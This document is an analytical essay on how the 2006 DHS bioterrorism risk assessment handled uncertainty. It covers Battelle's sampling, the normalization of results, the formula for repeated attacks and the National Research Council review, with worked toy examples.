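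Battelle treated the choice of agent differently. Intelligence analysts ranked the agents roughly by how likely terrorists were to select them, and Battelle made its own assessment from the agents' properties. It then raised the analysts' figure to the power 0.6 and its own to the power 0.4, and multiplied the two. Alan Washburn, an operations researcher who reviewed the model at the committee's invitation, thought these probabilities strongly influenced the final ranking. In *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008), he asks what an expert who already knew the agents' properties was supposed to make of Battelle's adjustment. Both powers are constants in the formula on the slides, so the calculation did not account for any ignorance about the right weights.

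To turn the distributions into complete event trees, Battelle used Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation that samples each distribution more evenly. The computer cut each parameter's distribution into 500 slices of equal probability and took one value from every slice. With 500 ordinary random draws, about 37% of the slices would be empty. The computer then shuffled the values and combined them into 500 sets. Each set describes one way the world might be, with a definite value for every parameter in the tree.

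This covers each parameter's range evenly, but 500 sets can include only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 3,000 parameters. Washburn suspected that the percentiles calculated from such a sample might be wrong. DHS replied that the method estimates the distribution without bias. But DHS conceded that 500 was "not really large" for so many parameters and that it had not checked whether the sample was big enough to reduce the error in the mean. The committee found no evidence that anyone had tested this design.

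The assessment also made its draws at different points in the tree independently, which may have been a bigger problem. Analysts who overrate terrorists' competence will probably overrate it at every step. Suppose each of four branch probabilities is equally likely to be half or double its best estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a one-in-sixteen chance that all four estimates are too low and the true product is 16 times the estimated one. If a single misjudgement causes all four errors, the chance is one in two. Independent draws therefore tend to understate the uncertainty in the total.

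### From 500 sets to 500 risk curves

The rest of the model dealt with harm. For each scenario, Battelle multiplied distributions for factors such as the size of the release, the number of people it affected and the effect of medical treatment. It drew 1,000 values from the result and sorted them into a histogram of ten bins, each covering a factor of ten. An attack that killed 1,100 people therefore went into the same bin as one that killed 9,000.

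The computer then took the first of the 500 parameter sets, calculated the probability of every scenario, and used these probabilities as weights to combine the histograms into one risk curve. It repeated this step for the other 499 sets, producing 500 curves for each agent. These were meant to form a family of risk curves like Kaplan and Garrick's, which would separate chance from ignorance. Battelle listed "the separation of uncertainties into aleatory and epistemic components" among the key elements of its approach.

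### What the bars on the main chart showed

Few officials could compare 28 families of 500 curves each, so the main chart reduced each family to a vertical line with a dot for the mean and ticks for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Each step up the chart's scale was a tenfold increase.

DHS's attachments give a formula for the ticks. Let Y be the harm from one agent and θ a complete set of parameters. For each of the 500 sets, DHS calculated E(Y|θ), the average harm if those parameter values were correct. It then sorted the 500 averages and put the ticks at about the 25th and the 475th. The second term in the law of total variance, the part due to ignorance, measures the spread of these averages. Averaging had already removed the part due to chance. A disease that usually dies out but occasionally kills a million people could therefore have a short bar if the analysts were confident of the average.

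Washburn reads the chart the same way and adds that if the analysts had known θ exactly, every bar would have shrunk to a point. The committee's own account is less consistent. The National Research Council chapter first describes the ticks as percentiles of expected fatalities, which agrees with DHS. Later, its step-by-step description says the computer calculated a mean and percentiles of the consequences within each of the 500 trees, which would measure chance. Wilson and Pollock, two committee members, give a third version in their appendix, *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities*. As they understood it, DHS averaged the 500 curves into one and took the mean and percentiles from that, which would make the bars percentiles of the combined distribution. They add that DHS also calculated percentiles across the whole set of curves.

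A toy event tree in their appendix shows how much the difference matters. Its four scenarios have average probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and harms of about 4,000, 4,500, 5,000 and 5,500 units respectively. Beta distributions represent ignorance about the branch probabilities, θ. The mean harm is 4,650 under every description. The 5th and 95th percentiles are about 3,950 and 5,550 for the combined distribution, but roughly 4,200 and 5,100 for E(Y|θ), the expected harm given the branch probabilities. A bar drawn by DHS's formula is therefore little more than half as long as one showing the combined distribution. In this example, ignorance accounts for only about 18% of the variance.

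DHS's description is more credible, because DHS had the model and wrote out the formula, and an outside reviewer agreed with DHS. But if members of the review committee could misread the bars after months of briefings, a busy official could easily have misread them too.

### How normalization affected the bars

The chart did not give numbers of deaths. DHS divided every figure by the total mean risk of all 28 agents, so that the dots added up to 1. The National Academies' *Lexicon* writes the value for agent i as

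Rᵢ = pᵢE(Cᵢ) / R

where pᵢ is the probability that attackers use the agent, E(Cᵢ) the expected harm if they do, and R the sum of pᵢE(Cᵢ) over all the agents. In the main text of its reply, DHS (2008) quotes the 2006 report's explanation that it set the total to 100 or 1 because of the uncertainties inherent in bioterrorism risk. The cost was that the chart no longer showed how large the risk was. If better detectors and quarantine cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, the committee pointed out, no number on the chart would change.

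Dividing by a constant also left the bars longer than a comparison between agents required. Suppose that agent X is always twice as dangerous as agent Y, but that the overall rate of attempts is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The risk from X is then 2 or 18 and the risk from Y is 1 or 9, and the mean total is 15. After normalization, X runs from 0.13 to 1.2 and Y from 0.07 to 0.6. The bars overlap for most of their length, although X is worse whichever rate is true. (The value of 1.2 would also mean that X accounts for 120% of the total risk.)

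Stephen Pollock, who co-wrote the appendix, raised this issue at the committee's first meeting in August 2006. Within days, he and Nancy McMillan, a Battelle statistician, had agreed by email that it would be better to calculate each agent's share of the total risk separately for each of the 500 parameter sets. In the example, X would then have two-thirds of the risk and Y one-third, with no spread. Pollock cautioned that the bars in the real model might not shrink, because that depended on how far the agents' risks rose and fell together.

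DHS used the length of the bars to decide which agents it could say differed in risk, and sorted the agents into tiers on that basis. Ignorance that affected all agents equally, such as ignorance about the overall rate of attempts, could therefore have lengthened the bars enough to put two agents in the same tier even if the analysts knew which was worse.

### Where ignorance went in as chance

A more serious defect in the bars came from the consequence distributions. Battelle intended these to capture only variability, and some of their inputs did vary from one attack to another, such as the population density of the city or the number of people in a crowd. But the National Research Council chapter reports that the factors in the consequence model got their values largely from experts' subjective probability distributions. Many such factors, such as the dose of a pathogen that infects a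 typical person, are fixed quantities that nobody knows well. If the experts misjudge that dose, the same error applies to every attack.

In a hypothetical attack, 10,000 people are infected and all receive treatment. Experts think it equally likely that 10% or 50% of them will die. If this reflects ignorance, the death rate belongs in the 500 parameter sets. About half the sets would then give 1,000 deaths and half 5,000, and the bar would run between those two numbers. If the model instead treats the death rate as variability and puts it in the consequence distribution, every set would give an even chance of 1,000 or 5,000 deaths, so all sets would have the same average of 3,000 and the bar would have no length.

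The chart averaged over the consequence distributions, which hid any ignorance the experts had included in them. The risk curves still showed that ignorance, but made it look like chance. The analysts did not know whether attacks would all have severe consequences or all have milder ones, but a reader of the curves would have thought that severity varied from one attack to the next.

The committee quotes a February 2007 presentation in which Battelle acknowledged, "Consequence uncertainty was omitted due to the overwhelming processing requirements." For anthrax alone, the model had nearly 140,000 different consequence distributions, each with 1,000 sampled values. Battelle calculated them once and reused them with all 500 event trees. To let the infectious dose or the death rate vary between trees, it would have had to recalculate them 500 times, producing about 70 billion values for one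 agent.

According to earlier slides on the plans for the next edition, Battelle did calculate consequence uncertainty for some agents, by multiplying the size of the release by one factor for ignorance about the infectious dose and another for errors in the modelling. This made the comparison between agents harder to interpret, since a longer bar could mean either that the analysts knew less about an agent or that Battelle had included more of their ignorance about it.

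DHS's claim to have separated the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore only partly right. The computer program had separate layers, and the distributions for branch probabilities were in the correct one. But Battelle assigned uncertainty to a layer mainly according to the part of the model it came from, treating uncertainty in the event tree as ignorance and most uncertainty about consequences as chance. For most agents, the bars showed how unsure the analysts were about attackers and interdiction, but not how unsure they were about the disease. For a little-studied pathogen, the uncertainty left out may well have been larger than the uncertainty shown.

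### Changes planned for 2008

Battelle knew about the problem before the committee's final report. In its slides for the 2008 edition, it proposed to draw important consequence parameters, including the infectious dose, in the Latin hypercube sample and to recalculate the consequences for each draw. It planned to replace the single computer used in 2006 with a cluster. In February 2007, DHS told the committee that in future the bars would include epistemic uncertainty about the consequence models.

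A new model of medical treatment and the spread of disease explicitly separated uncertain inputs from variable ones. The uncertain inputs included death rates with and without treatment and the average number of people whom one patient infects. The variable inputs included the duration of illness, hospital occupancy, the time needed to identify an attack and the effectiveness of preventive drugs. Classifying drug effectiveness as variable is debatable. It may differ between patients, but a drug's average effectiveness against a given pathogen is a fixed number that researchers may not know.

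DHS also planned to change how it questioned experts. In a demonstration example, an expert judges one of four options the most likely and the others 25%, 50% and 75% less likely, which gives average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expert then states that the true probability of the first option is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.6 as outside that range. Software would immediately draw the resulting distributions, and the expert could widen or narrow them without changing the averages, so the widths would come from the experts instead of a default rule. Each elicitation would take at least two sessions, a week or two apart, following a model from nuclear risk studies.

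Two more changes depended on keeping the layers separate. DHS reported in its reply that it had adopted Pollock's method of calculating each agent's share within each draw for the 2008 edition. It also planned to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the uncertainty in the risk, and to use the results to decide which gaps in knowledge to close first. In the 2006 edition, DHS had set these priorities more crudely, by weighting the uncertainty about each agent by that agent's risk.

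None of this would have accounted for doubts about the structure of the models. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who attended part of a briefing on the 2008 plans, raised this problem in comments that DHS attached to its reply. As far as he could tell, the proposed disease model assumed that a pathogen enters a closed population once. But attackers might strike repeatedly, or an outbreak abroad might keep reintroducing the disease, and a country that could contain one outbreak might not be able to contain several. Lipsitch warned that varying the parameters of a fixed model could "vastly underestimate" the uncertainty about what would happen.

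## What did the 2008 review object to, and what did DHS answer?

In its final review, published in September 2008, the committee advised DHS to stop representing ignorance about branch probabilities altogether, rather than to separate it from randomness. Washburn, the outside reviewer, gave the same advice, although he complained that the bars on the main chart showed ignorance and left out chance. DHS accepted the committee's mathematics but defended using distributions for the branch probabilities, because it thought leaders had to see how unsure the analysts were.

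### The case for single probabilities

The National Research Council committee wanted experts to give one probability for each outcome in the event tree instead of a distribution over possible probabilities. In the summary of its review, the committee called the distributions an unnecessary complication because DHS would get the same results from their averages alone.

Wilson and Pollock illustrated this with their toy event tree, in which attackers choose one of two agents and then one of two targets. Wilson and Pollock calculated the distribution of harm in four ways: with a million complete random draws, with 500 parameter sets as DHS had done, with average branch probabilities and simulated harm, and with average branch probabilities and exact formulas for the harm. The four results agreed well, and the last took almost no computing. (The agreement holds for the harm from a single attack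 and depends on some conditions about the tree.)

The other objections were practical. The branch probabilities at any one step must add up to 1, so an expert who gives distributions for them also has to judge how they vary together. The National Research Council chapter cites research suggesting that experts usually can't do this for many quantities at once. The number of judgements was also a problem, since the choice of agent alone involved 896 branches. Washburn understood why DHS had not wanted to ask experts for a distribution for each. The committee also found the software slow and dependent on its creators, and wanted a model that officials could rerun quickly with new assumptions.

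DHS had asked the committee to look for emerging ways of handling large uncertainties, such as fuzzy logic. The committee answered that probability theory was suited to the task and that DHS needed no alternative, which ruled out the bounds that Ferson and Darby favoured.

The committee acknowledged that its simplification would lose the family of risk curves. But it argued that none of the analyses in the 2006 edition, and none of the improvements it recommended, could make "meaningful use" of more than the curves' average.

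That claim went too far. The committee's own chapter includes a diagram, adapted from the 2006 assessment, that shows why the distinction matters. Fixing a weakness in the country's defences lowers an agent's risk, while filling a gap in knowledge leaves the risk unchanged but shortens the bar showing its uncertainty. The length of that bar can't be calculated from the average curve. DHS had used the distinction to identify areas for research, including terrorists' preferences and the properties of the agents.

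Pollock's method of calculating each agent's share of the total risk also needs the individual parameter sets, not just the average curve. According to DHS, the committee saw the 2006 chart redrawn this way in October 2006 and considered it an appropriate picture of relative risk.

The committee did want officials to see more of the judgements behind the ranking. It suggested printing, next to each agent's bar, the experts' probability that terrorists would select that agent. In its illustration, three agents together accounted for 80% of the probability. With these figures, officials could have seen whether an agent ranked high because it was deadly or because experts expected terrorists to choose it, but not how sure the experts were.

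### Washburn's objection to the bars

Washburn taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California from 1970 until 2006 and submitted his review in July 2007. He worked mainly from documents, and DHS later pointed out that he had attended none of the committee's meetings or briefings.

Washburn thought the bars showed experts' uncertainty about the branch probabilities but "suppress[ed] all of the aleatoric variability". He was not certain how officials were supposed to use the chart. He guessed it was meant to support the argument that, although agent 1 causes more deaths on average, the government should spend its money on agent 2 because even a small chance of the very high losses it could cause is unacceptable. If so, the bars were too short, because they did not include the variation between one attack and another. He expected the problem to be worst for infectious agents, because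 an outbreak may end after a few cases or spread across a country, whereas a toxin harms only the people exposed to it.

Washburn's main suggestion was to "keep it simple" and ask experts directly for the branch probabilities. He did not propose separate bars for chance and ignorance. He conceded that experts would be uncomfortable giving definite numbers, but thought they would be no happier choosing the two parameters of a beta distribution. He argued that including epistemic uncertainty about the branches would gain very little, and that most textbooks on decision theory don't even discuss it. Without that uncertainty, DHS could have used standard software for decision trees.

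If DHS had followed both his suggestions, the bars would have shown the combined distribution, which includes chance. But readers could not have told how much of each bar's length came from ignorance.

### How much of the spread the bars left out

Wilson and Pollock's example gives a way to test Washburn's objection. Their appendix doesn't divide the variance between chance and ignorance, but its inputs are sufficient to do so. The harm in each of the four scenarios follows a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, with these values:

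| Scenario | Average probability | Mean harm | Variance of harm within the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, target 1 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Agent 1, target 2 | 0.1 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Agent 2, target 1 | 0.3 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Agent 2, target 2 | 0.2 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

Weighting the mean harms by their probabilities gives 4,650. The total variance has two sources, the variation within each scenario and the differences between scenarios:

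Within scenarios: 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 4,500 + 0.3 × 2,500 + 0.2 × 5,500 = 3,100

Between scenarios: 0.4 × 650² + 0.1 × 150² + 0.3 × 350² + 0.2 × 850² = 352,500

The total is 355,600, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 596.

The next step is to find how much of this comes from ignorance about the branch probabilities. Let A be the probability that attackers choose agent 1. Let T₁ be the probability that they choose target 1 if they have agent 1, and T₂ the same probability if they have agent 2. If all three were known, the expected harm would be

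E(Y|θ) = A(4,500 − 500T₁) + (1 − A)(5,500 − 500T₂)

Wilson and Pollock gave A an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. For T₁ the figures are 0.8 and about 0.0267, and for T₂ they are 0.6 and 0.04. Agent 1 therefore causes an average harm of 4,100 and agent 2 an average of 5,200, a difference of 1,100. The variance of E(Y|θ) is

From ignorance about A: 1,100² × 0.05 = 60,500

From ignorance about T₁ and T₂: 0.3 × 500² × 0.0267 + 0.3 × 500² × 0.04 = 5,000

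The 0.3 is the average of both A² and (1 − A)². The two lines add up to a variance of 65,500, or a standard deviation of about 256. Ignorance therefore accounts for 18% of the total variance of 355,600, and a bar that shows only ignorance omits the other 82%.

Nearly all of the omitted variance comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The harm distributions within the scenarios contribute only 3,100. In this example both steps are attackers' choices, so most of what is treated as chance in the calculation comes from the assumption that attackers choose at random.

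The 82% figure applies only to a toy example, and the BTRA's actual results are secret. The harms in the example all fall between about 4,000 and 5,500, while real attacks could kill nobody or tens of thousands of people. Chance could therefore account for a larger share of the real variance, though that also depends on how unsure the experts were.

A small change to the example shows why Washburn was most concerned about infectious agents. Suppose agent 2 at target 2 causes no harm 99 times out of 100 and a harm of 550,000 the other time. The mean is still 5,500, so the bar for E(Y|θ) stays the same length. But the standard deviation of the harm rises from 596 to about 24,500, and ignorance now accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance.

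Adding chance to the bar would not have solved this problem. The overall probability of the large outbreak is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, which is too small to affect a 95th percentile. A bar for the combined distribution would run from 0 to about 5,050 and would not show that a harm of 550,000 was possible, whereas a risk curve would. The 2006 assessment did include a separate ranking for high-consequence events, which discarded outcomes below a threshold number of deaths and compared agents on the rest.

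Washburn found a similar problem with how the model handled repeated attacks. In the model, a successful group kept attacking until somebody stopped it, and the model accounted for this by raising the frequency of attacks. He noted that this scaling gives the right average harm but the wrong distribution of total harm. DHS agreed that finding the total harm from a campaign required adding up the separate attacks, but it had chosen to describe the harm from one attack at a time. By its figures for groups that produced the agent within the US, each further attack had a 0.64 probability of success. Such a group would carry out 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, successful attacks on average, but about one group in six would carry out five or more, which would be a different problem for a hospital system from five attacks spread over many years.

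This part of the model also contained the only mathematical error that DHS admitted. Its formula gave an average of 5.9 attacks instead of 2.8. DHS said the error did not affect the published results, because normalization cancelled any factor common to all agents. This is nearly right, but the formula overstated the number of attacks by a factor of 2.14 for domestic production and 1.71 for production abroad, so the error would have cancelled exactly only if every agent had the same mix of the two. The difference would hardly have been visible on a chart whose scale rose in tenfold steps.

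### Why DHS defended the distributions

DHS received a draft of the review in January 2008 to check it for classified information, and wrote a long technical rebuttal. It agreed that the calculation in Wilson and Pollock's appendix was correct. But DHS argued that using only averages would "grossly overstate our confidence in risk results", and that without the bars that separated the tiers, decision-makers would have accepted a ranking from "1 to N" as sound.

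DHS also disputed the claim that nobody had used the risk curves. The first figure in the results chapter of the 2006 assessment showed a family of these curves, and an appendix used them to analyze individual agents over 83 pages. On the saving in computer time, DHS said that solving the event tree took only minutes and that most of the work was in calculating the consequences. It found the recommendation hard to reconcile with other chapters of the draft, where the committee had said that risk analysis must address uncertainty and that analysts must communicate it clearly to decision-makers.

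The evidence about the curves is a better answer to the draft than to the published review. In the draft, as DHS quotes it, the committee wrote that no analysis in the 2006 assessment used the additional information in the curves. In the published version, the claim is more cautious and concerns "meaningful use". DHS wrote that it had drawn "several striking conclusions" from the first figure, but it did not explain how the distance between the curves had contributed to them.

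The charge of overconfidence depends on what the bars are meant to show. In the toy example, a bar for the combined distribution is nearly twice as long as one for the expected harm that DHS plotted. The combined distribution can be calculated from average branch probabilities alone, so if DHS had followed the committee's advice and plotted the harm from an attack, its bars would have become longer. They would have shrunk to points only if DHS had kept plotting expected harm.

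Expected harm was, however, the right quantity for sorting agents into tiers. Suppose analysts know for certain that agent X kills 2,000 people per attack on average and agent Y kills 1,000, but a single attack with either can kill anywhere from a hundred to ten thousand. DHS's formula would give two separate points. Washburn's longer bars, which include chance, would overlap almost completely despite the known difference in averages. They would be useful to a hospital preparing for one attack, but they would have made the tiers harder to draw.

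DHS therefore had the better argument about the ranking. But its bars fell short of the principle behind them, because many of their widths came from a default rule and they left out most of the ignorance about the diseases.

The committee had its own doubts about a strict ranking. If one cheap measure worked against several lower-tier infectious agents, a list of individual agents would not show its value. Washburn made the same point about contagious diseases, most of which ranked low individually. More accurate bars would not solve this problem, which comes from assessing each agent separately.

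DHS also defended its results with a second method, which scored the agents on several criteria without using the event tree. The two methods agreed on 75% to 80% of the prioritization. This agreement is some reassurance, though less than if the methods had used entirely separate evidence. The other 20% to 25% of the prioritization depended on the choice of method. The bars did not include that uncertainty, and neither would the committee's single probabilities.

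### The committee's verdict

The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the BTRA until DHS had corrected its deficiencies. It also recommended an independent technical panel to oversee the work. The treatment of ignorance was at most a secondary reason for the committee's conclusion. According to DHS, the draft review based that conclusion on mathematical errors and on four recommendations, which concerned intelligent adversaries, normalization, the complexity of the disease model, and the need to count more kinds of harm. The recommendation on expert elicitation was not among the four. The published summary refers to the review's recommendations in general.

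DHS protested that the committee's interim report had called the same method "adequate but incomplete." The committee explained that it had changed its view because of further meetings and the full 2006 assessment, which it received later. DHS replied that it had sent copies of the assessment to the committee's chair and another member in October 2006, before the interim report came out. DHS also thought the published criticisms did not justify discarding the whole analysis.

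Five committee members repeated the criticism later that year in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's assessment of the method. They considered the calculation of branch probabilities overly elaborate, and warned that the disease models created an "illusion" of precision because they needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list, not even anthrax.

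The warning applies equally to the single probabilities that the committee wanted. Like a very detailed model, a simple model with one number at each branch can look more precise than its data allow. If an expert says only 0.3, readers can't tell whether 0.03 would surprise the expert.

### What DHS did in later editions

In a public statement after the review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but it does not seem to have included the recommendation to use single probabilities. For the 2008 edition, DHS was moving to a more flexible way of representing ignorance, the generalized Dirichlet distribution. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution describes a set of uncertain probabilities that add up to 1, but uses one setting to control how uncertain they all are. The generalized version lets an expert be fairly sure about one option and very unsure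 about another. DHS wanted this flexibility mainly for combining the opinions of several experts.

Steve Bennett, who managed the programme, described the 2008 edition at a symposium in New Mexico that May. That edition covered 38 human and five livestock pathogens, and most of its branch probabilities came from structured interviews with intelligence analysts. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2008), Bennett said that characterizing the uncertainty and conveying it to decision-makers were among the hardest parts of the assessment.

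The symposium brought together 29 specialists from eight countries, and nearly all reported trouble with uncertainty. The Australian speaker said his country did not capture uncertainty the way the American methods did. The British planned around reasonable worst cases, which participants noted allow for uncertainty without quantifying it. Participants also complained that decision-makers wanted advice without uncertainty.

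Some of the discussion supported DHS's worry about a strict ranking. Participants preferred rating risks to ranking them, because politicians might give all the money to whatever came first. Another suggestion was to classify uncertainties, so that analysts could tell decision-makers whether an uncertainty came from a gap in knowledge or from the novelty of the threat. This would not have separated chance from ignorance, but it too was meant to tell readers why a range was wide.

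Later outside reviews mostly asked DHS to report more about uncertainty. A separate National Academies committee that examined risk analysis across the department saw little evidence that DHS knew the full range of available tools, including those for deep uncertainty, where analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the Coast Guard, a part of DHS, for reporting its risk reduction as a single figure. In *Coast Guard Risk Management*, GAO wanted a range of plausible estimates instead, which supports DHS's case against relying on averages.

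GAO also audited how DHS produced and used its assessments. It found that DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services worked together on them but had no written procedures for developing them. Without such procedures, analysts could easily classify an uncertainty differently from one edition to the next. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS had used the assessments to directly inform only two of 12 response plans. Planners in those two cases thought the assessments were more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions.

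DHS made more use of uncertainty in choosing research. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), which examined the 2010 and 2016 editions, describes how DHS set the agenda of its biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Officials prioritized data about agents that strongly affected the estimated consequences and were also highly uncertain. They said the laboratory's results had helped update the data on eight agents since 2010.

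This rule is sensible if "uncertain" means unknown and not merely variable. It also directed research towards the consequences of an attack, where the 2006 bars had left out most of what was unknown.

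## When are average probabilities enough?

The committee used a short proof to argue that DHS needed only average branch probabilities. The proof is correct for the harm from a single attack, and DHS accepted it. But the proof depends on conditions that the 2006 model met only because of how Battelle built it, and real attacks may not meet them.

### The committee's proof

Suppose an attack can end in any of n scenarios. Let ξᵢ be the probability of scenario i, and let fᵢ(x) be its consequence distribution, where x is the level of harm. If the analysts knew every ξᵢ, the distribution of harm would be a weighted sum:

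f(x | ξ) = ξ₁f₁(x) + … + ξₙfₙ(x)

They don't know the ξᵢ, so they average the sum over all the values they think possible. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the fᵢ(x) stay the same throughout. Therefore

f(x) = E(ξ₁)f₁(x) + … + E(ξₙ)fₙ(x)

The National Research Council chapter concludes that the analysts' uncertainty about each scenario's probability, ξᵢ, affects the combined distribution, including its percentiles, only through the mean of ξᵢ.

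For example, suppose that an attack causes either a small outbreak or a large one, and that more than 1,000 people die in 2% of small outbreaks and 60% of large ones. Analysts think the share of attacks that cause a large outbreak is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The probability of more than 1,000 deaths is then either 7.8% or 31%, which averages 19.4%. Using the average share, 30%, gives the same result, since 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%.

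The proof holds even if the scenario probabilities depend heavily on one another, but it assumes that the harm in each scenario does not depend on the probabilities. Suppose a skilled group would succeed with probability 0.9, and a success would kill 9,000 people on average. An unskilled group would succeed with probability 0.1, and a success would kill 1,000 on average. If analysts think the group is equally likely to be either, an attempt will kill 4,100 people on average, but multiplying the average probability by the average harm gives 2,500. This problem could not arise in the 2006 BTRA, which used the same consequence distributions with all 500 parameter sets. DHS planned to draw some consequence parameters as well for the 2008 edition, so the problem could arise there.

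### Steps that share an unknown

Experts gave Battelle branch probabilities, not the probabilities of whole scenarios, so the calculation has to multiply them. For two uncertain quantities P and Q,

E(PQ) = E(P)E(Q) + Cov(P, Q)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far they rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

Washburn stated that, for a whole tree, the averages are sufficient as long as the branch probabilities at different steps are independent and none of them enters the calculation of a scenario more than once. Because the independence condition had confused people, he later added a note explaining that it applies to the analysts' uncertainty about the probabilities at each step. The attackers' choice at one step may still affect their choice at the next.

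The BTRA met this condition because its computer drew the branch probabilities at different steps independently. Wilson and Pollock did the same in their toy tree, so they could multiply an average of 0.5 for agent 1 by an average of 0.8 for target 1 and get 0.4 for the scenario. Dependence would have made little difference in that tree. If those two probabilities rose and fell together as closely as possible, the scenario's probability would be at most 0.44, and the mean harm of 4,650 would fall by less than 20.

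Dependence matters much more when attackers have to succeed at every step. Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 because nobody knows whether the group is competent. The average is 0.5, so multiplying averages gives 0.25 for two steps. The correct answer is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, which is 0.41. The error grows with the number of steps:

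| Steps | Product of the averages | Correct average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.295 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.174 | 179 |

Multiplying average probabilities can also overstate the risk. Analysts might know that a group has one good scientist but not whether that person works on production or dispersal. If the step with the scientist has a 0.9 probability of success and the other step 0.1, the probability of succeeding at both is 0.09. But if the scientist is equally likely to work on either step, each step has an average probability of 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, almost three times the correct figure.

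So the committee's shortcut would have reproduced the BTRA's average risk, along with any error from drawing each step's probability independently. If the experts were unsure about terrorists' competence in general, that average was probably too low.

Single probabilities can still give the right answer if experts account for what they can infer from earlier successes. Once a group has succeeded at the first step, the probability that it is competent rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that it succeeds at the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability that a group succeeds at both steps is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The branch probabilities in an event tree are supposed to be conditional on earlier outcomes, so the tree should use 0.82. But an expert who considers the second step by itself will say 0.5, and the experts in 2006 had found conditional questions hard.

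The BTRA also could not represent some answers of this kind. According to DHS, only one of the three interdiction steps that applied to repeated attacks, the one during transport and storage, depended on any other stage of the tree. A group that had escaped detection during production was therefore no more likely to escape it during the attack. A simple remedy is to add a step at the start of the tree for whether the group is competent, with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, and to use 0.9 or 0.1 in later steps depending on that answer. The tree then gives 0.41 without any distributions over probabilities. The BTRA's division of attackers into four kinds of group partly served this purpose, but it could not represent doubt about how competent each kind was.

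### The formula for repeated attacks

In the BTRA, a group that had succeeded once kept attacking until somebody stopped it. Let λ′ be the probability that each further attack succeeds. The probability of exactly n further successes is λ′ⁿ(1 − λ′), because n attacks succeed and the next one fails. This gives an average of λ′/(1 − λ′) further successes, and adding the first attack makes the expected total

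1 + λ′/(1 − λ′) = 1/(1 − λ′)

If λ′ is 0.9, the group carries out 10 successful attacks on average. If λ′ is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, its average is still 0.9, but the expected number of attacks is either 6.7 or 20, for an average of 13.3. The formula curves upwards, so underestimating λ′ causes a larger error in the expected number of attacks than overestimating it by the same amount. Washburn's condition fails here because λ′ enters the calculation again with every further attack.

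Battelle's formula for the expected number of attacks was wrong even apart from the question of ignorance. The 2006 report gave it as 1 + λ′/(1 + λ′)². When committee members visited Battelle that October, they pointed out that this gives only 1.25 attacks if λ′ is 1, although attackers who always succeed would never stop. Battelle's briefing material of March 2007 changed the plus sign in the denominator to a minus, giving 1 + λ′/(1 − λ′)², which was also wrong. With λ′ at 0.9, the first version gives 1.25 attacks and the second gives 91.

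DHS replied that the first version was a misprint that no calculation had used. The second version caused the error DHS admitted, which gave 5.9 attacks instead of 2.8 for production within the US.

DHS got both figures by putting the average value of λ′, 0.64, into the two formulas. But neither formula gives the correct average this way if λ′ is uncertain. Suppose λ′ is equally likely to be 0.44 or 0.84, which also averages 0.64. The right formula then averages 4.0 attacks and the wrong one 18, so the mistake multiplies the estimated risk by 4.5. DHS's reply gives only averages for λ′, which aren't enough to work out the real factor.

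DHS's argument that normalization cancelled the error works for the dots on the main chart but not for the bars, whose length depends on how much the number of attacks varies between parameter sets. In the example, uncertainty about λ′ alone would make a bar span a factor of 3.5 with the right formula and 14 with the wrong one. If the model calculated the number of attacks separately for each of the 500 sets, the mistake made the bars too long and could have affected the tiers, and DHS was wrong to say that the normalized results were "completely unaffected". Pollock's method of calculating each agent's share within each set would also have removed this effect.

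The National Research Council committee doubted that even the right formula described reality, because security would tighten after a first attack, changing λ′. DHS answered that the model did allow for some tightening by multiplying the chance of escaping each of the three interdiction steps by 0.9, which cut the chance of a further success to about 0.7 of its original value. The committee wanted DHS to delete the stage. For the 2008 edition, DHS instead asked intelligence analysts directly how many successful attacks a group would carry out. This avoids the curved formula, because expected harm can be calculated directly from the average number of attacks, as long as uncertainty about that number is unrelated to uncertainty about the harm from each attack.

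### Rules that demand confidence

Averages are also insufficient when a rule asks how sure the analysts are, like the one for cleaning up contaminated sites. Suppose a regulator will license a laboratory only if analysts are 95% sure that the frequency of a dangerous release is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Here are three invented laboratories:

| Laboratory | What the analysts believe about the yearly frequency | Average | Licensed? |
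|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in 20,000, known exactly | 0.5 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Y | 90% chance of 1 in 100,000, 10% chance of 4.1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | No |
| Z | 96% chance of 1 in a million, 4% chance of 1 in 100 | 4 in 10,000 | Yes |

X and Y have the same average, so the average alone can't show which of them meets the rule. But Z also meets the rule, even though its average frequency is eight times Y's. A 95% rule doesn't account for how bad the remaining 5% is. If a release from either laboratory would do the same harm, the public would be safer with Y than with Z.

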